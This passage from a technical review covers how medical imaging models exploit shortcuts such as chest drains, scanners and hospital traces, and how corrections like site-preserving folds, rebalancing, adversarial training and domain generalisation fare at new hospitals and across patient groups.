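The hospital used to choose among versions of a model cannot also supply the final external test, because the best score among many versions is partly luck. If 20 equally good versions had a true AUROC of 0.80 and independent errors of 0.022, the best would score about 0.84 by chance. The real effect would be smaller because versions tested on the same patients have correlated errors. But it would still favour the corrected model over a standard one if the developer tried more versions of the corrected model.

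### Keeping each hospital within one fold

Developers without an external hospital can often get a more realistic estimate of how a model will perform at a new hospital by splitting their existing data differently. Ordinary cross-validation tests a model on each fold of the data after training it on the others. Patients from one hospital usually end up in several folds, so the model is tested on hospitals that were also in its training data. Howard and colleagues proposed keeping all the patients from a hospital in the same fold. An optimisation program assigns hospitals to folds so that the feature being predicted is about equally common in each.

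One study used slides of six types of cancer from more than 3,000 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a US collection to which many hospitals contributed. Networks could identify the hospital from the slide almost perfectly, with average AUROCs between 0.964 and 0.998. The study then trained networks to predict 58 features of the patients and tumours, once with ordinary folds and once with site-preserving folds, which keep all of a hospital's slides in the same fold. AUROC was 0.069 lower on average with site-preserving folds. Networks could predict 56 of the features with ordinary folds, but could no longer predict 20 of those with site-preserving folds.

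| Feature | Ordinary folds | Site-preserving folds |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression, squamous lung cancer | 0.589 | 0.485 |
| Genetic ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| Mucinous type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

With site-preserving folds, models could still predict most features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade. They could also still predict *BRAF* mutations and microsatellite instability in colorectal cancer, which earlier models had predicted successfully in external data. This suggests that site-preserving folds can identify features that models are unlikely to predict well in external data.

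Shortcuts may not explain the whole drop. If a real link between tissue and outcome exists at only one hospital, the method hides that too. Chance may also explain part of the drop for rare mutations. Seven of the 58 features had clearly uneven folds, all of them in colorectal cancer, where fewer hospitals contributed. Every slide still comes from TCGA, so a model can use any trait the whole collection shares.

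Developers can use site-preserving folds to judge a correction, although the folds themselves correct only the estimate of accuracy and not the model. A successful correction should narrow the gap between scores from the two kinds of folds without lowering the site-preserving score. Howard and colleagues tested colour correction, which makes slides from different laboratories look more alike, and found mixed results. Networks could still identify the hospital with an average AUROC above 0.85. Of the predictable features, 85% to 89% still scored lower with site-preserving folds, compared with 91% without colour correction. But the share that became undetectable fell from 36% to between 18% and 27%.

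### Estimating external accuracy by shuffling

Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, offer an estimate that requires neither external data nor a record of the hospital. They shuffle the pixels within each image, the time points within each recording, or the words and letters within each text. This destroys the anatomy, the heartbeat or the meaning but preserves overall properties such as the proportion of dark pixels. If a model trained on shuffled data can still predict the disease, they assume that it is using differences in how hospitals collected the data. Their formula subtracts that advantage:

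estimated external AUROC = ordinary AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5

They compared the estimate with real external results in five kinds of data. These are seven of their 11 comparisons, with small discrepancies due to rounding:

| Training data | Ordinary | Shuffled | Estimate | External |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, MIMIC (tested on CheXpert) | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays, CheXpert (tested on MIMIC) | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
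| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans, lung scarring and inflammation | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Electrocardiograms | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| Lung sounds | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge summaries, readmission | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On average, the ordinary score was 0.20 too high and the estimate 0.04 too low, but for electrocardiograms the estimate was 0.18 too low. One of the two diagnoses was thickened heart muscle, which can raise the voltage of the signal, and shuffling the time points leaves the voltages unchanged. The formula therefore probably treated a real sign of disease as a shortcut. The shuffled model's score of 0.60 on shuffled electrocardiograms from the other hospital, which is above chance, supports this explanation. For models trained on CheXpert alone, the ordinary score was closer to the external result than the estimate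 was.

Shuffling also misses shortcuts that depend on shape or position. A chest drain covers few pixels, so shuffling is a poor test of whether a model still uses drains. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest hiding the disease another way, such as by masking the lungs. They also warn that the estimate is not a lower limit on external accuracy.

### A test with two machines of the same model

Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, tested both an image correction and a data correction. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the resulting sound waves, which reveal blood and oxygen. The study used calf images of 142 healthy volunteers and 153 patients with peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries in the legs. The images came from two machines of the same commercial model.

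The researchers first corrected the images for broken and mistimed sensors, noise patterns and differences in skin depth. A measure of how strongly the images depended on the machine fell from 0.440 to 0.189, and the two sets of images looked much more alike. Yet a network could still identify the machine with an AUROC of 1.0, and with 0.98 from a 3 by 3 millimetre square, so looking at the images was not a reliable way to judge the correction.

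They then trained disease models on the corrected images, varying how strongly the disease was associated with one machine. Every training set had 96 people, half from each machine and half with the disease, so neither the amount of data nor the disease's prevalence could explain a difference between models. The test set had 16 people for each combination of machine and diagnosis.

This one balanced set was enough to calculate performance for any strength of the link, because overall sensitivity is a weighted average of the sensitivity on each machine:

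sensitivity(φ) = [(1 + φ)/2] × sensitivity₁ + [(1 − φ)/2] × sensitivity₂

The correlation φ runs from −1, when all the sick patients are on machine 2 and all the healthy people are on machine 1, to 1, when the reverse is true. Specificity uses the same weights, swapped between the machines. Developers with enough cases in each combination of machine and diagnosis can use the same method to draw a curve from aligned to inverted data without building several test sets.

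A model trained at φ = −0.5 (75% of its training cases were aligned) did well only when the test data had a link at least as strong. Its AUROC fell steadily as the link weakened and reversed. Its specificity was 50 percentage points higher on machine 1 than on machine 2, and its sensitivity was 31 points lower. A model trained on balanced data had a stable AUROC throughout. Its specificity and sensitivity differed between machines by 7 and 13 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. However, each combination had so few people that the confidence intervals included differences of up to 31 and 44 points.

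Balancing the data therefore clearly reduced reliance on the machine, whereas correcting the images left enough traces of it for a model to exploit. The study does not show how either correction would affect accuracy at a new hospital, because all the patients attended the same one. The two machines were also different versions of the same device, so identical machines might be harder to tell apart.

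### When one shortcut replaces another

A model can pass every test for one shortcut and still depend on a different one. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* notes that the usual tests confirm only that a model avoids the known shortcut, not that it uses meaningful features.

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, demonstrated the problem with composite photographs of cars. The task was to tell city cars from country cars. In the training images, the background and an object beside the car each matched the type of car 95% of the time. The researchers then corrected networks using labels for the background only. These are the percentages of test images that each network classified correctly:

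| Training | Background misleading | Object misleading | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.2 | 86.5 | 29.3 |
| Undersampling, background only | 93.9 | 56.2 | 56.8 |
| Group DRO, background only | 91.8 | 69.1 | 39.5 |
| Final layer retrained, background only | 87.6 | 83.8 | 38.5 |
| Group DRO, both shortcuts | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |

All three background corrections improved performance when the background was misleading but reduced it when the object was misleading. A developer who tested only the background would have considered all three successful. They would also have missed the damage if they had checked worst-group accuracy, because it rose each time.

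Li, Evtimov and colleagues interpret the drop as greater reliance on the object. Alavi gives a mathematical explanation in which reliance on the remaining shortcut need not increase. In a simplified case, each cue adds to or subtracts from the evidence for the right diagnosis, and the model is correct if the total is above zero. Suppose the lung contributes 3, a drain 4 and a hospital marker 2. For a patient with an untreated pneumothorax, the missing drain counts against the right diagnosis. If the marker supports it, the total is 3 − 4 + 2 = 1, and the model is correct. Removing the marker leaves 3 − 4 = −1, and the model misses the case. It relies on drains no more than before, but it has lost the marker that compensated for the missing drain.

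Removing the drain first would have worked better. The signs of disease in the lung would then outweigh even a misleading marker (3 − 2 = 1), so the model would be correct for every patient whose lungs show the disease. In Alavi's model, developers should remove the strongest shortcuts first and can stop once the signs of disease outweigh the remaining shortcuts combined. The theory correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise or fall in 99.4% of 19,200 simulated comparisons, but those simulations used the same simple additive structure as the theory. To find out whether the correction made a real network rely more on a second shortcut, a developer can add that shortcut to the same images before and after the correction and compare how far the scores move.

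The closest medical evidence concerns differences between patient groups, not marks in images. *Empirical Comparison of Post-processing Debiasing Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers in Healthcare* examined how adjusting predictions to make them fairer for one protected attribute, such as race or sex, affected fairness for the others. One method, reject option classification, widened differences in error rates for an untargeted attribute in 36% of cases. Three other methods generally improved fairness for untargeted attributes.

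### The second audit

The second audit starts with the corrected data. Discarding images to balance drains across diagnoses can create a new link between the diagnosis and age or scanner, so developers should recalculate utility and detectability for every recorded attribute. They can also rerun detectors for a single property, like those Zhang and colleagues built for contrast and sharpness. The audit should include the date of each scan, even if all the scans came from one machine. Bender and colleagues point out that sensors wear out and software changes, so date can become a shortcut if a study recruits patients first and healthy volunteers later.

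Developers then test the retrained model for each attribute and for combinations of them. In *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions*, correcting for ethnoracial group and gender separately reduced average calibration error across the combined groups by 11% in one dataset, while correcting for the combinations reduced it by 22%. In a second dataset, the reductions were 23% and 28%.

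The audit method also needs a test with a known answer. *ICON decomposition* (2026), which audits nine artefacts in skin images together, includes a network trained without one of them, an artificial microscope border. The network cannot have learned to use the border, so an audit that reports reliance on it is wrong.

If the second audit leads to another correction, the data used to find the new shortcut become development data. The final comparison then needs data from patients who were not in either audit.

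## What happens at new hospitals

Most of the tests described so far used patients from the training hospitals, or test sets that researchers had rearranged to expose a shortcut. A hospital considering a corrected model needs to know whether that model will read the hospital's own images better than the original would. Some researchers have corrected a known shortcut, such as the chest drain, and then tested the model at other hospitals. Others have trained models on data from several hospitals, using methods that suppress whatever differs between them, without identifying a specific shortcut.

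The best-known failure at new hospitals is in detecting COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed that networks trained on pooled X-rays looked accurate on images from the same sources but failed on images from other sources.

Training on data in which infected and uninfected patients come from the same hospitals can recover much of the performance lost at new hospitals. In the comparison by Zhang, Griner and colleagues, using such data instead of the mismatched COVIDx collection lowered the internal test score by 0.22 but raised the external score by about 0.18, to about 0.77. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so matching may not explain the whole gain, and a model with that external score still makes many errors.

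### Showing the network where the disease is

Rueckel and colleagues tried to make a network less dependent on chest drains by training it to locate the pneumothorax. Annotators outlined the gap between the collapsed lung and the chest wall with a polygon, and expert radiologists checked the outlines. One part of the network learned to reproduce the outline, and a second part then estimated the probability of pneumothorax for the whole image. Detecting a drain helps little with drawing the outline, so this training should direct the network towards the edge of the lung. The team did not outline the drains, but they recorded which patients had one so that they could score the network separately on patients with and without drains.

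The test images were 3,062 X-rays from a Munich hospital, all of patients lying on their backs. Established algorithms trained only on public images, without outlines, reached an AUROC of at most 0.778 there. The team compared two of its own prototypes in detail, using the 677 images with a pneumothorax on one side and the 2,302 without any:

| | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 112,120 | 75,067 |
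| Positive training images with an outline | 47% | 100% |
| Training images from the Munich hospital | None | 3.4% |
| AUROC, all positives | 0.726 | 0.877 |
| AUROC, positives with a drain | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| AUROC, positives without a drain | 0.601 | 0.831 |

The AUROC gap between patients with and without a drain shrank from 0.17 to 0.06, because AUROC rose almost twice as much for patients without one. For pneumothoraces wider than 1 cm, the remaining gap was no longer statistically significant. The hardest task was distinguishing patients who had a pneumothorax but no drain from patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax. Algorithm 1 did no better than chance on this task, whatever the size of the pneumothorax, while Algorithm 2 did significantly better when the pneumothorax was wider than 1 cm.

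The improvement cannot be credited to the outlines alone, because the training data also changed. More than half of Algorithm 2's images came from clinics that had contributed nothing to Algorithm 1. Some came from the Munich hospital, so Munich was not strictly an external test for Algorithm 2, as it was for Algorithm 1. The hospital had set aside 766 positive images for training, and Algorithm 2 was trained on only 3,993 positives in total, so up to a fifth of its positives could have come from Munich, though Rueckel and colleagues consider the overlap too small to matter much. The Munich images also included pneumothoraces without drains and drains without pneumothoraces, the kinds of cases that weaken a shortcut. To isolate the effect of the outlines, a developer would have to train the same network twice on the same images, once with the outlines and once without.

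Outlines on only some images may not be enough. Algorithm 1 had them for almost half of its positives and still relied heavily on drains. Annotators also could not outline all of the very small pneumothoraces, which Rueckel and colleagues suggest is one reason Algorithm 2 remained biased on the smallest ones. They also propose that outlining the disease could suppress shortcuts that nobody has identified. This would be useful because most corrections require knowing what the shortcut is, but they measured only the effect of drains.

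### Why an overall score can hide the benefit

The Munich data also show why one AUROC per hospital is a poor way to judge a correction for drains. AUROC is an average over every possible pair of a sick and a healthy patient. In Munich, 75% of the patients with a one-sided pneumothorax had a drain, compared with 13% of those without a pneumothorax. The pairs therefore divide as follows:

| Sick patient | Healthy patient | Share of all pairs | Effect of relying on drains |
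|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | No drain | 65% | Helps |
| No drain | No drain | 22% | None |
| Drain | Drain | 10% | None |
| No drain | Drain | 3% | Misleads |

Suppose a correction lowers AUROC by 0.03 for pairs in which drains help the model and raises it by 0.40 for pairs in which drains mislead it. The overall AUROC falls by about 0.007, although the model has become far safer for untreated patients. A developer who looked only at the overall AUROC would reject the correction. The same correction could raise the overall AUROC at a hospital where most patients arrive untreated, because the shares of the two kinds of pairs would be different.

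### A coding agent instructed to avoid drains

In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, Zhao, Hauke and colleagues (2026) tested a correction for drains on a wider range of outside data. They studied whether clinicians can develop a model by describing what they want to a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs programs. For the pneumothorax task, the clinician explained that drains can mislead a model and asked for one that did not rely on them. The agent then chose the correction itself.

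In an earlier version of the study, the agent was Claude Opus 4.6. It started with a simple working model and tried up to 30 times to improve it, training for 40 minutes each time. It kept a change only if it raised the validation score, and the test images stayed hidden until the end.

The agent first checked whether drains predicted the diagnosis in SIIM-ACR, a public collection of pneumothorax X-rays. It found drains in 59.9% of the positive training images and 10.2% of the negative ones. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so a rule that predicts pneumothorax from the drain alone should score about (0.599 + 0.898)/2, or 0.75. It scored 0.746 on the test set.

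The correction that the agent assembled combined several familiar methods:

- It sampled the four combinations of drain and diagnosis equally often.
- It added an adversary with a gradient reversal layer, so that the encoder would hold less information about drains. A strength of 0.1 had little effect, values well above 0.3 made training unstable, and the agent settled on 0.3.
- It blended pairs of training images and softened the labels slightly, which discourages overconfident predictions.

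The starting network also learned to outline the pneumothorax, as in the Munich study.

### How much the model still used drains

Zhao and colleagues measured reliance with a *partial correlation* between the model's score and the probability of a drain. An ordinary correlation would be misleading, because a perfect model also gives higher scores to patients with drains, who more often have a pneumothorax. The partial correlation removes the part that the diagnosis explains:

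r(s,d given y) = [r(s,d) − r(s,y) r(d,y)] / √{[1 − r(s,y)²][1 − r(d,y)²]}

Here s is the model's score, d is the probability of a drain and y is the diagnosis. In the earlier example of 400 X-rays, the correlation between drain and diagnosis is 0.5. If a model's score has a correlation of 0.6 with the diagnosis and responds only to the lungs, its correlation with drains will be 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the partial correlation will be zero. If its correlation with drains is 0.5 instead, the partial correlation is 0.29, which suggests that the drain affects the score directly.

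In the earlier version of the study, the partial correlation on SIIM-ACR fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The median score for patients who had a drain but no pneumothorax fell from 0.55 to 0.38, so a typical such patient no longer set off a false alarm. Patients with drains accounted for 60% of false alarms before the correction and 31% after. On the NIH images, for which the agent developed a separate model, that share fell from 50% to 18%.

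The share of false alarms that occur in patients with drains is weak evidence by itself, because it also falls when the model raises more false alarms in other patients. Suppose the original model raised 100 false alarms, 60 of them in patients with drains. The share would fall to 31% if only 18 of those 60 remained and the other 40 were unchanged, or if all 100 remained and the corrected model raised 94 more in patients without drains. The lower median score and the lower partial correlation make the first explanation more likely.

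The later version of the study reports a much larger effect, with the partial correlation falling from 0.53 to 0.07. Squaring these figures gives the share of the remaining variation in scores associated with drains, which fell from 28% to 0.5%. The ideal correlation may not be zero, because doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one. A model that responds properly to size could therefore keep some correlation with drains among sick patients.

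### Performance away from the training data

For the later version, the agent developed the model on 86,524 NIH images. Zhao and colleagues then tested it on the NIH test set and five other cohorts:

| Cohort | Test images | Relation to the training data |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 25,596 | Same collection |
| SIIM-ACR | 2,201 | Listed as external, but overlaps in origin |
| CheXpert (United States) | 181,739 | New source |
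| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 18,000 | New source |
| Aachen (Germany) | 6,490 | New source |
| Nagoya (Japan) | 1,196 | New source |

On images without a drain, AUROC rose in five test cohorts, including VinDr-CXR and Nagoya. This is the most important result for undiagnosed patients. Drains cannot help either model rank these images, so the higher score means that the corrected model recognises untreated pneumothorax better. Together with the partial correlation, this is evidence that the correction reduced reliance on the shortcut and improved diagnosis at other hospitals. AUROC for all images may have changed differently, because it also depends on the many pairs of images in which a drain points to the right answer.

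Rueckel and colleagues note that all 2,349 outlined images they took from the SIIM-ACR collection were originally NIH images, so SIIM-ACR does not test an NIH-trained model at a new hospital. Some of its test images could show patients who were also in the training set, unless the developers checked for them. The other four cohorts come from new sources.

The drain labels are another source of uncertainty, because a second network supplied them. The agent had trained this detector on a subset of the NIH images with drain annotations. On held-out images from that subset, it found every drain and was right 97.1% of the time, but nobody verified its labels at the other hospitals. Zhao and colleagues set its threshold low, at 0.05, to miss as few drains as possible. This suits the test on drain-free images because it removes doubtful cases. If some images with drains remained anyway, they would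 probably have raised the original model's score more than the corrected model's, and the true improvement would be larger than the measured one.

It is less clear which part of the correction worked. Blending images, softening labels and 30 rounds of tuning can all improve a network that has no shortcut. A fair control would be a model that the agent tuned for just as long without the instruction about drains. The agent also chose among versions by their AUROC on validation data, which can favour a shortcut if those data contain it. Reliance on drains still fell, which suggests that the correction was strong enough to outweigh any such bias.

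Zhao and colleagues caution that the agent corrected a shortcut that a clinician had named. A model can stop using that shortcut and still fail at a new hospital because of differences in scanners, labelling habits or other factors that nobody mentioned.

### Training on several hospitals at once

*Domain generalisation* methods are meant to deal with such unnamed differences. The developer trains on several hospitals, tells the algorithm which image came from which, and tries to keep only what works at all of them. Formally, the aim is a model f that minimises

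max_e R_e(f)

where R_e is the average error at hospital e and the maximum covers every hospital where the model might be used. Since developers have data from only a few hospitals, each method uses the differences among those few as a guide to the rest.

One method, variance risk extrapolation (VREx), adds a training penalty based on how much the model's error varies between hospitals. Suppose a model that uses a shortcut has an error of 5% at one hospital and 25% at another, while a model that ignores the shortcut has an error of 16% at both. Standard training on equal numbers of patients from each hospital would select the first model, because its average error is only 15%. VREx with a large enough penalty would select the second.

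The penalty has no effect on a shortcut that works equally well at every training hospital. Drains are associated with pneumothorax wherever doctors treat the condition, so comparing hospitals may never reveal that a model is using them. Domain generalisation is therefore better suited to shortcuts that vary between hospitals, such as scanners, text markers and local referral patterns.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared seven of these methods with standard training. They trained networks on X-rays from two US collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and tested them on PadChest, from Spain. One set of networks detected eight findings and another detected only pneumonia. These are the AUROCs on PadChest when the team chose settings using data from the training hospitals:

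| Method | What it does | Eight findings | Pneumonia only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Minimises average error | 0.862 | 0.718 |
| Group DRO | Minimises error at the worst hospital | 0.856 | 0.725 |
| Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) | Seeks features for which the same final layer is best at every hospital | 0.857 | 0.711 |
| VREx | Penalises the variance of error between hospitals | 0.846 | 0.719 |
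| Risk variance penalisation (RVP) | Penalises the standard deviation of error | 0.847 | 0.727 |
| Gradient alignment (IGA) | Makes hospitals push the network in similar directions | 0.794 | 0.639 |
| CORAL | Matches the mean and covariance of features between hospitals | 0.855 | 0.756 |
| Meta-learning (MLDG) | Practises transfer between the training hospitals | 0.803 | 0.600 |
| Standard training on PadChest itself | Shows what local data would achieve | 0.894 | 0.841 |

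None of the seven methods beat standard training on the eight findings, and two were clearly worse. For pneumonia, CORAL closed 0.038 of the 0.123 gap between standard training and a model trained on local data. But the scores for standard training had a standard deviation of 0.053 between runs, so this gain is not convincing. CORAL's own scores hardly varied (0.007), and that consistency may be more useful than the gain to a developer who will train only one final model.

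The comparison is limited to one external dataset and training data from two hospitals. With only two hospitals to train on, an algorithm has little basis for identifying which differences between them are accidental.

### When invariance helps and when it costs accuracy

The same study tested the methods on intensive-care records from 30,680 patients across the United States, using the first 48 hours of data to predict death in hospital. The researchers held out the South as the test region because its patients seemed the most distinctive. Standard training on the other regions scored 0.879 there, slightly better than the 0.852 from training in the South itself, so the region was not really a new environment for the model. Strengthening the penalties substantially reduced performance, because imposing invariance where hospitals hardly differ can discard useful information without any benefit.

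Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues then added a shortcut to the records, a yes-or-no item that matched the outcome 80% to 100% of the time in the three training regions but only 10% of the time in the South. In a separate validation group, the item was unrelated to the outcome.

| How the team chose the settings | Standard training | Best of the seven methods |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the training regions | 0.305 | 0.400 |
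| The validation group without the link | 0.678 | 0.733 |

The best method raised AUROC by about 0.10 when the researchers chose settings on data that contained the shortcut. Changing only the validation data raised the score for standard training by 0.37. Both approaches still scored well below the roughly 0.87 that a model reached without the planted shortcut. A developer with a small balanced validation set may gain more from using it to choose a model than from adopting a more complicated training method, at least when the shortcut is this strong.

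More varied training data also helped. In a related experiment, the researchers shifted patients' recorded weight up or down according to the outcome, by different amounts in each region. With standard training, the score in the South was 0.388 when the training regions were fairly similar and 0.556 when they differed more, although the shortcut's average strength was the same.

Giving a model an attribute such as the patient's sex can make a shortcut worse. In one version of the intensive-care data, the researchers selected records so that most of the deaths in the training regions were among men and the pattern reversed in the South. In the South, standard training scored 0.766 without sex as an input and 0.652 with it. The domain generalisation methods did little to prevent this drop. An attribute is a sensible input only if its relation to the disease will hold at the new hospital.

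### Pathology slides

Laboratories stain tissue differently and scan it on different machines, so pathology slides carry strong traces of their origin. Many developers now start from foundation models trained on large, varied collections of slides, hoping that this will make the features robust. *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, a benchmark from 2026, tested ten of these models on slides from centres and scanners that supplied no training data for the final classifier.

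At new sources, the models still performed well when deciding whether a whole slide contained a tumour, but their accuracy clearly fell when assigning small patches to one of several tissue types. Cross-validation that mixed the sources had hidden this loss, much as ordinary folds did in Howard and colleagues' study. Part of the difference between the tasks may be that a tumour might be visible in many patches of a whole slide, so errors on some of them may matter less.

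Results also depended on the foundation model. Virchow2 and UNI2-h were the most stable across centres and scanners, while Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 lost the most performance on the patch task. The benchmark tested no correction, so it shows how much a developer can gain by choosing a different encoder, but not whether removing traces of the laboratory would help further.

Older studies of smaller networks did test corrections. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues cite a benchmark in which two domain generalisation methods were each more than ten percentage points less accurate than standard training at detecting tumours in slides from several hospitals. *Domain Adversarial RetinaNet as a Reference Algorithm for the MItosis DOmain Generalization* (2021) reports a more encouraging result from using adversarial training to find dividing cells on slides from different scanners. This training improved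 detection mainly on scanners absent from the training data and left performance on familiar ones about the same. The final model had an F1 score of 0.718, and four of the 17 entries did better in the competition for which it served as a reference.

A simpler approach is to vary the colours of the training slides at random, so that the exact shade of the stain no longer helps the model. *Domain Generalization in Computational Pathology* (2023) compared how well 28 methods tell dividing cells from lookalikes, using 354 images with about 20,500 labelled cells. The images covered five types of tumour from humans and dogs, and the study trained on all but one type at a time and tested on the type left out. Random changes of stain colour performed consistently well and were the best method overall. This result concerns transfer between tissues and species more than between hospitals.

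The colour correction in Howard and colleagues' study tried to give every slide the same appearance, but the hospital remained easy to identify. Random recolouring instead varies the colours during training, which makes colour a less reliable clue, though it too leaves other signs of the hospital in place.

### Unfamiliar scanners

Newer evidence suggests that domain generalisation can help in radiology. Yesil (2026), in *AI Domain Generalization Improves Cross-Scanner Accuracy*, summarises an evaluation from the *Journal of Imaging Informatics in Medicine* that compared six methods with standard training. The researchers held out each group of scans in turn for testing and trained on the rest. The two tasks were grading the aggressiveness of prostate cancer on MRI scans from the ProstateNet collection and classifying breast density on mammograms from the DMIST collection.

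On the prostate scans, models trained the standard way had an average AUROC of 0.613 on unfamiliar groups. Those trained with the best method, Fish, averaged 0.678, a statistically significant difference. Fish favours training steps that reduce the error in several groups at once. The study found similar improvements for breast density.

This result is more positive than the chest X-ray result, but the two don't contradict each other. Fish was not among the seven methods that Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues tested, and prostate MRI scans may vary more between machines than chest X-rays do. The best of six scores also tends to be higher than it would be on new data. Even if the whole gain is real, an AUROC of 0.678 is too low for a model to grade cancers on its own, and Yesil notes that performance was still worse on unfamiliar scanners than on familiar ones. A hospital with a different scanner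 would still need to test the model locally.

Correcting the images may work better when the difference between machines is mostly one of brightness and contrast. *BreastMammo and DenseMammo* (2026) uses *histogram matching*, which replaces each grey level in an image with the level that has the same rank in a reference:

x′ = F_ref⁻¹(F(x))

Here F(x) is the share of pixels in the original image that are no brighter than x, and F_ref is the same function for the reference. A pixel brighter than 80% of the original image gets a value brighter than 80% of the reference. The method uses only the pixels that show the breast, because the black background would otherwise distort the ranks.

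The best network had an AUROC of 0.983 for breast density in internal cross-validation. On two external datasets, TNMammo and LUMINA, histogram matching reduced the differences between sources and significantly outperformed both mixing the styles of different images during training and altering their frequency content. Dense tissue looks white on a mammogram, so histogram matching could have erased some of the evidence for density by giving every breast the same distribution of grey levels. The high internal score suggests that the tissue's pattern still carried enough information. The same adjustment might be riskier for a disease that shows mainly as a change in brightness.

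Methods that penalise differences between hospitals, such as IRM and VREx, have been tested less on mammograms. *Revisiting Invariant Learning for Out-of-Domain Generalization on Multi-Site Mammogram Datasets* (2025) notes that earlier work applied these two methods in limited settings such as small crops around a lesion, which leave out much of the surrounding evidence about the scanner.

### Reduced reliance and better accuracy

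A method can remove traces of a hospital without improving diagnosis. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, describes a voice study in which removing information about the recording centre made the model less dependent on it but could lower accuracy at the centres it was trained on. The review recommends reporting both how well a model detects the disease and how well its features still identify the site. It also warns against relying on a high external score alone. For example, a model for knee osteoarthritis reached an AUROC of 0.990 on an outside dataset, but that result is hard to interpret unless the two datasets define severity the same way and include similar patients.

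The table below lists shortcut reliance and performance on outside data separately. Bissoto and colleagues' skin study shows most clearly that one can improve without the other. Erasing the background helped more than adversarial training when the artefacts were misleading, but only adversarial training improved results on outside images. ISNet, which penalises use of the background, has some of the largest gains on external data, but these scores alone cannot show how much of the gain came from removing a shortcut. Zhao and colleagues' study has the best combination of evidence because it reports both lower reliance on the shortcut and better performance on untreated patients at several new sources.

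| Study | Shortcut and correction | Outside data | Reliance on the shortcut | AUROC on outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zech and colleagues | Hospital; equal disease rates | 1 hospital network | Inferred from a lower home score (0.899 → 0.739) | 0.641 → 0.732, uncertain |
| Rueckel and colleagues | Drains; outlines of the disease and new training data | 1 hospital, partly in the training data | Gap between groups 0.17 → 0.06 | 0.726 → 0.877 |
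| Zhao and colleagues | Drains; rebalancing and adversarial training | 4 new sources | Partial correlation 0.53 → 0.07 | Higher on drain-free images |
| Bissoto and colleagues | Skin artefacts; background erased | 1 collection | Inverted test 0.447 → 0.624 | 0.722 → 0.705 |
| Bissoto and colleagues | Skin artefacts; adversarial training | 1 collection | Inverted test 0.447 → 0.514 | 0.722 → 0.760 |
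| Harkness and colleagues | Marks outside the lungs; cropping | 2 sources | More false alarms on front-to-back images | 0.78 → 0.77 in Leeds |
| Bassi and colleagues | Background; heatmap penalty | Outside sources for 2 diseases | Not isolated by the external test | 0.808 → 0.952 (COVID-19), 0.576 → 0.809 (tuberculosis) |
| Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues | Unnamed site differences; CORAL | 1 collection | Not isolated by the external test | 0.862 → 0.855 (eight findings), 0.718 → 0.756 (pneumonia) |
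| Yesil | Unnamed scanner differences; Fish | Each group of prostate scans in turn | Not isolated by the external test | 0.613 → 0.678 |
| Bender and colleagues | Imaging machine; balanced training data | None | Stable when the link reversed | Not tested |

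## What happens in new patient populations

A model can keep its average accuracy at a new hospital and still get worse for some patients there. Age, sex and race can act as shortcuts because networks detect them easily in many medical images and they often correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. Unlike drains and rulers, they can reflect real differences in risk, as age does for many diseases, so a model that ignores them may lose valid evidence. When correcting for these shortcuts, researchers also measure performance gaps between groups, not only accuracy.

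Race is the hardest of the three to classify. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* that race may affect disease indirectly, for example through socioeconomic status, and that this effect may vary by place and over time. A link between race and a diagnosis that is real at the training hospital can therefore be misleading at another hospital.

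### Three ways a gap can change

Much of this research concerns *underdiagnosis*, which *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* defines as falsely claiming that a patient is healthy. The *fairness gap* is then the difference between two groups in the share of sick patients the model misses. An invented example shows why the gap alone is not enough:

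| Model and hospital | Missed in group A | Missed in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, home hospital | 10% | 30% | 20 points |
| First correction, home hospital | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Second correction, home hospital | 27% | 30% | 3 points |
| First correction, new hospital | 12% | 32% | 20 points |

The first correction helps group B without harming group A. The second leaves a smaller gap between the groups, but only because the model misses more patients in group A, which researchers call *levelling down*. Similarly, the consolidation result in Gulamali and colleagues' study showed a narrower gap while the model got worse for both groups. In the last row, the first correction helped at the original site, but the gap returned at the next one. Developers therefore need to report each group's error rate at more than one hospital.

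### Encoded demographics and fairness gaps

Yang and colleagues tested on a large scale whether removing demographic shortcuts narrows such gaps. They trained most of their models on MIMIC-CXR and combined five other chest X-ray datasets into an external test set.

| Collection | Location | Images | Race recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston, US | 357,167 | Yes |
| CheXpert | Stanford, US | 222,792 | Yes |
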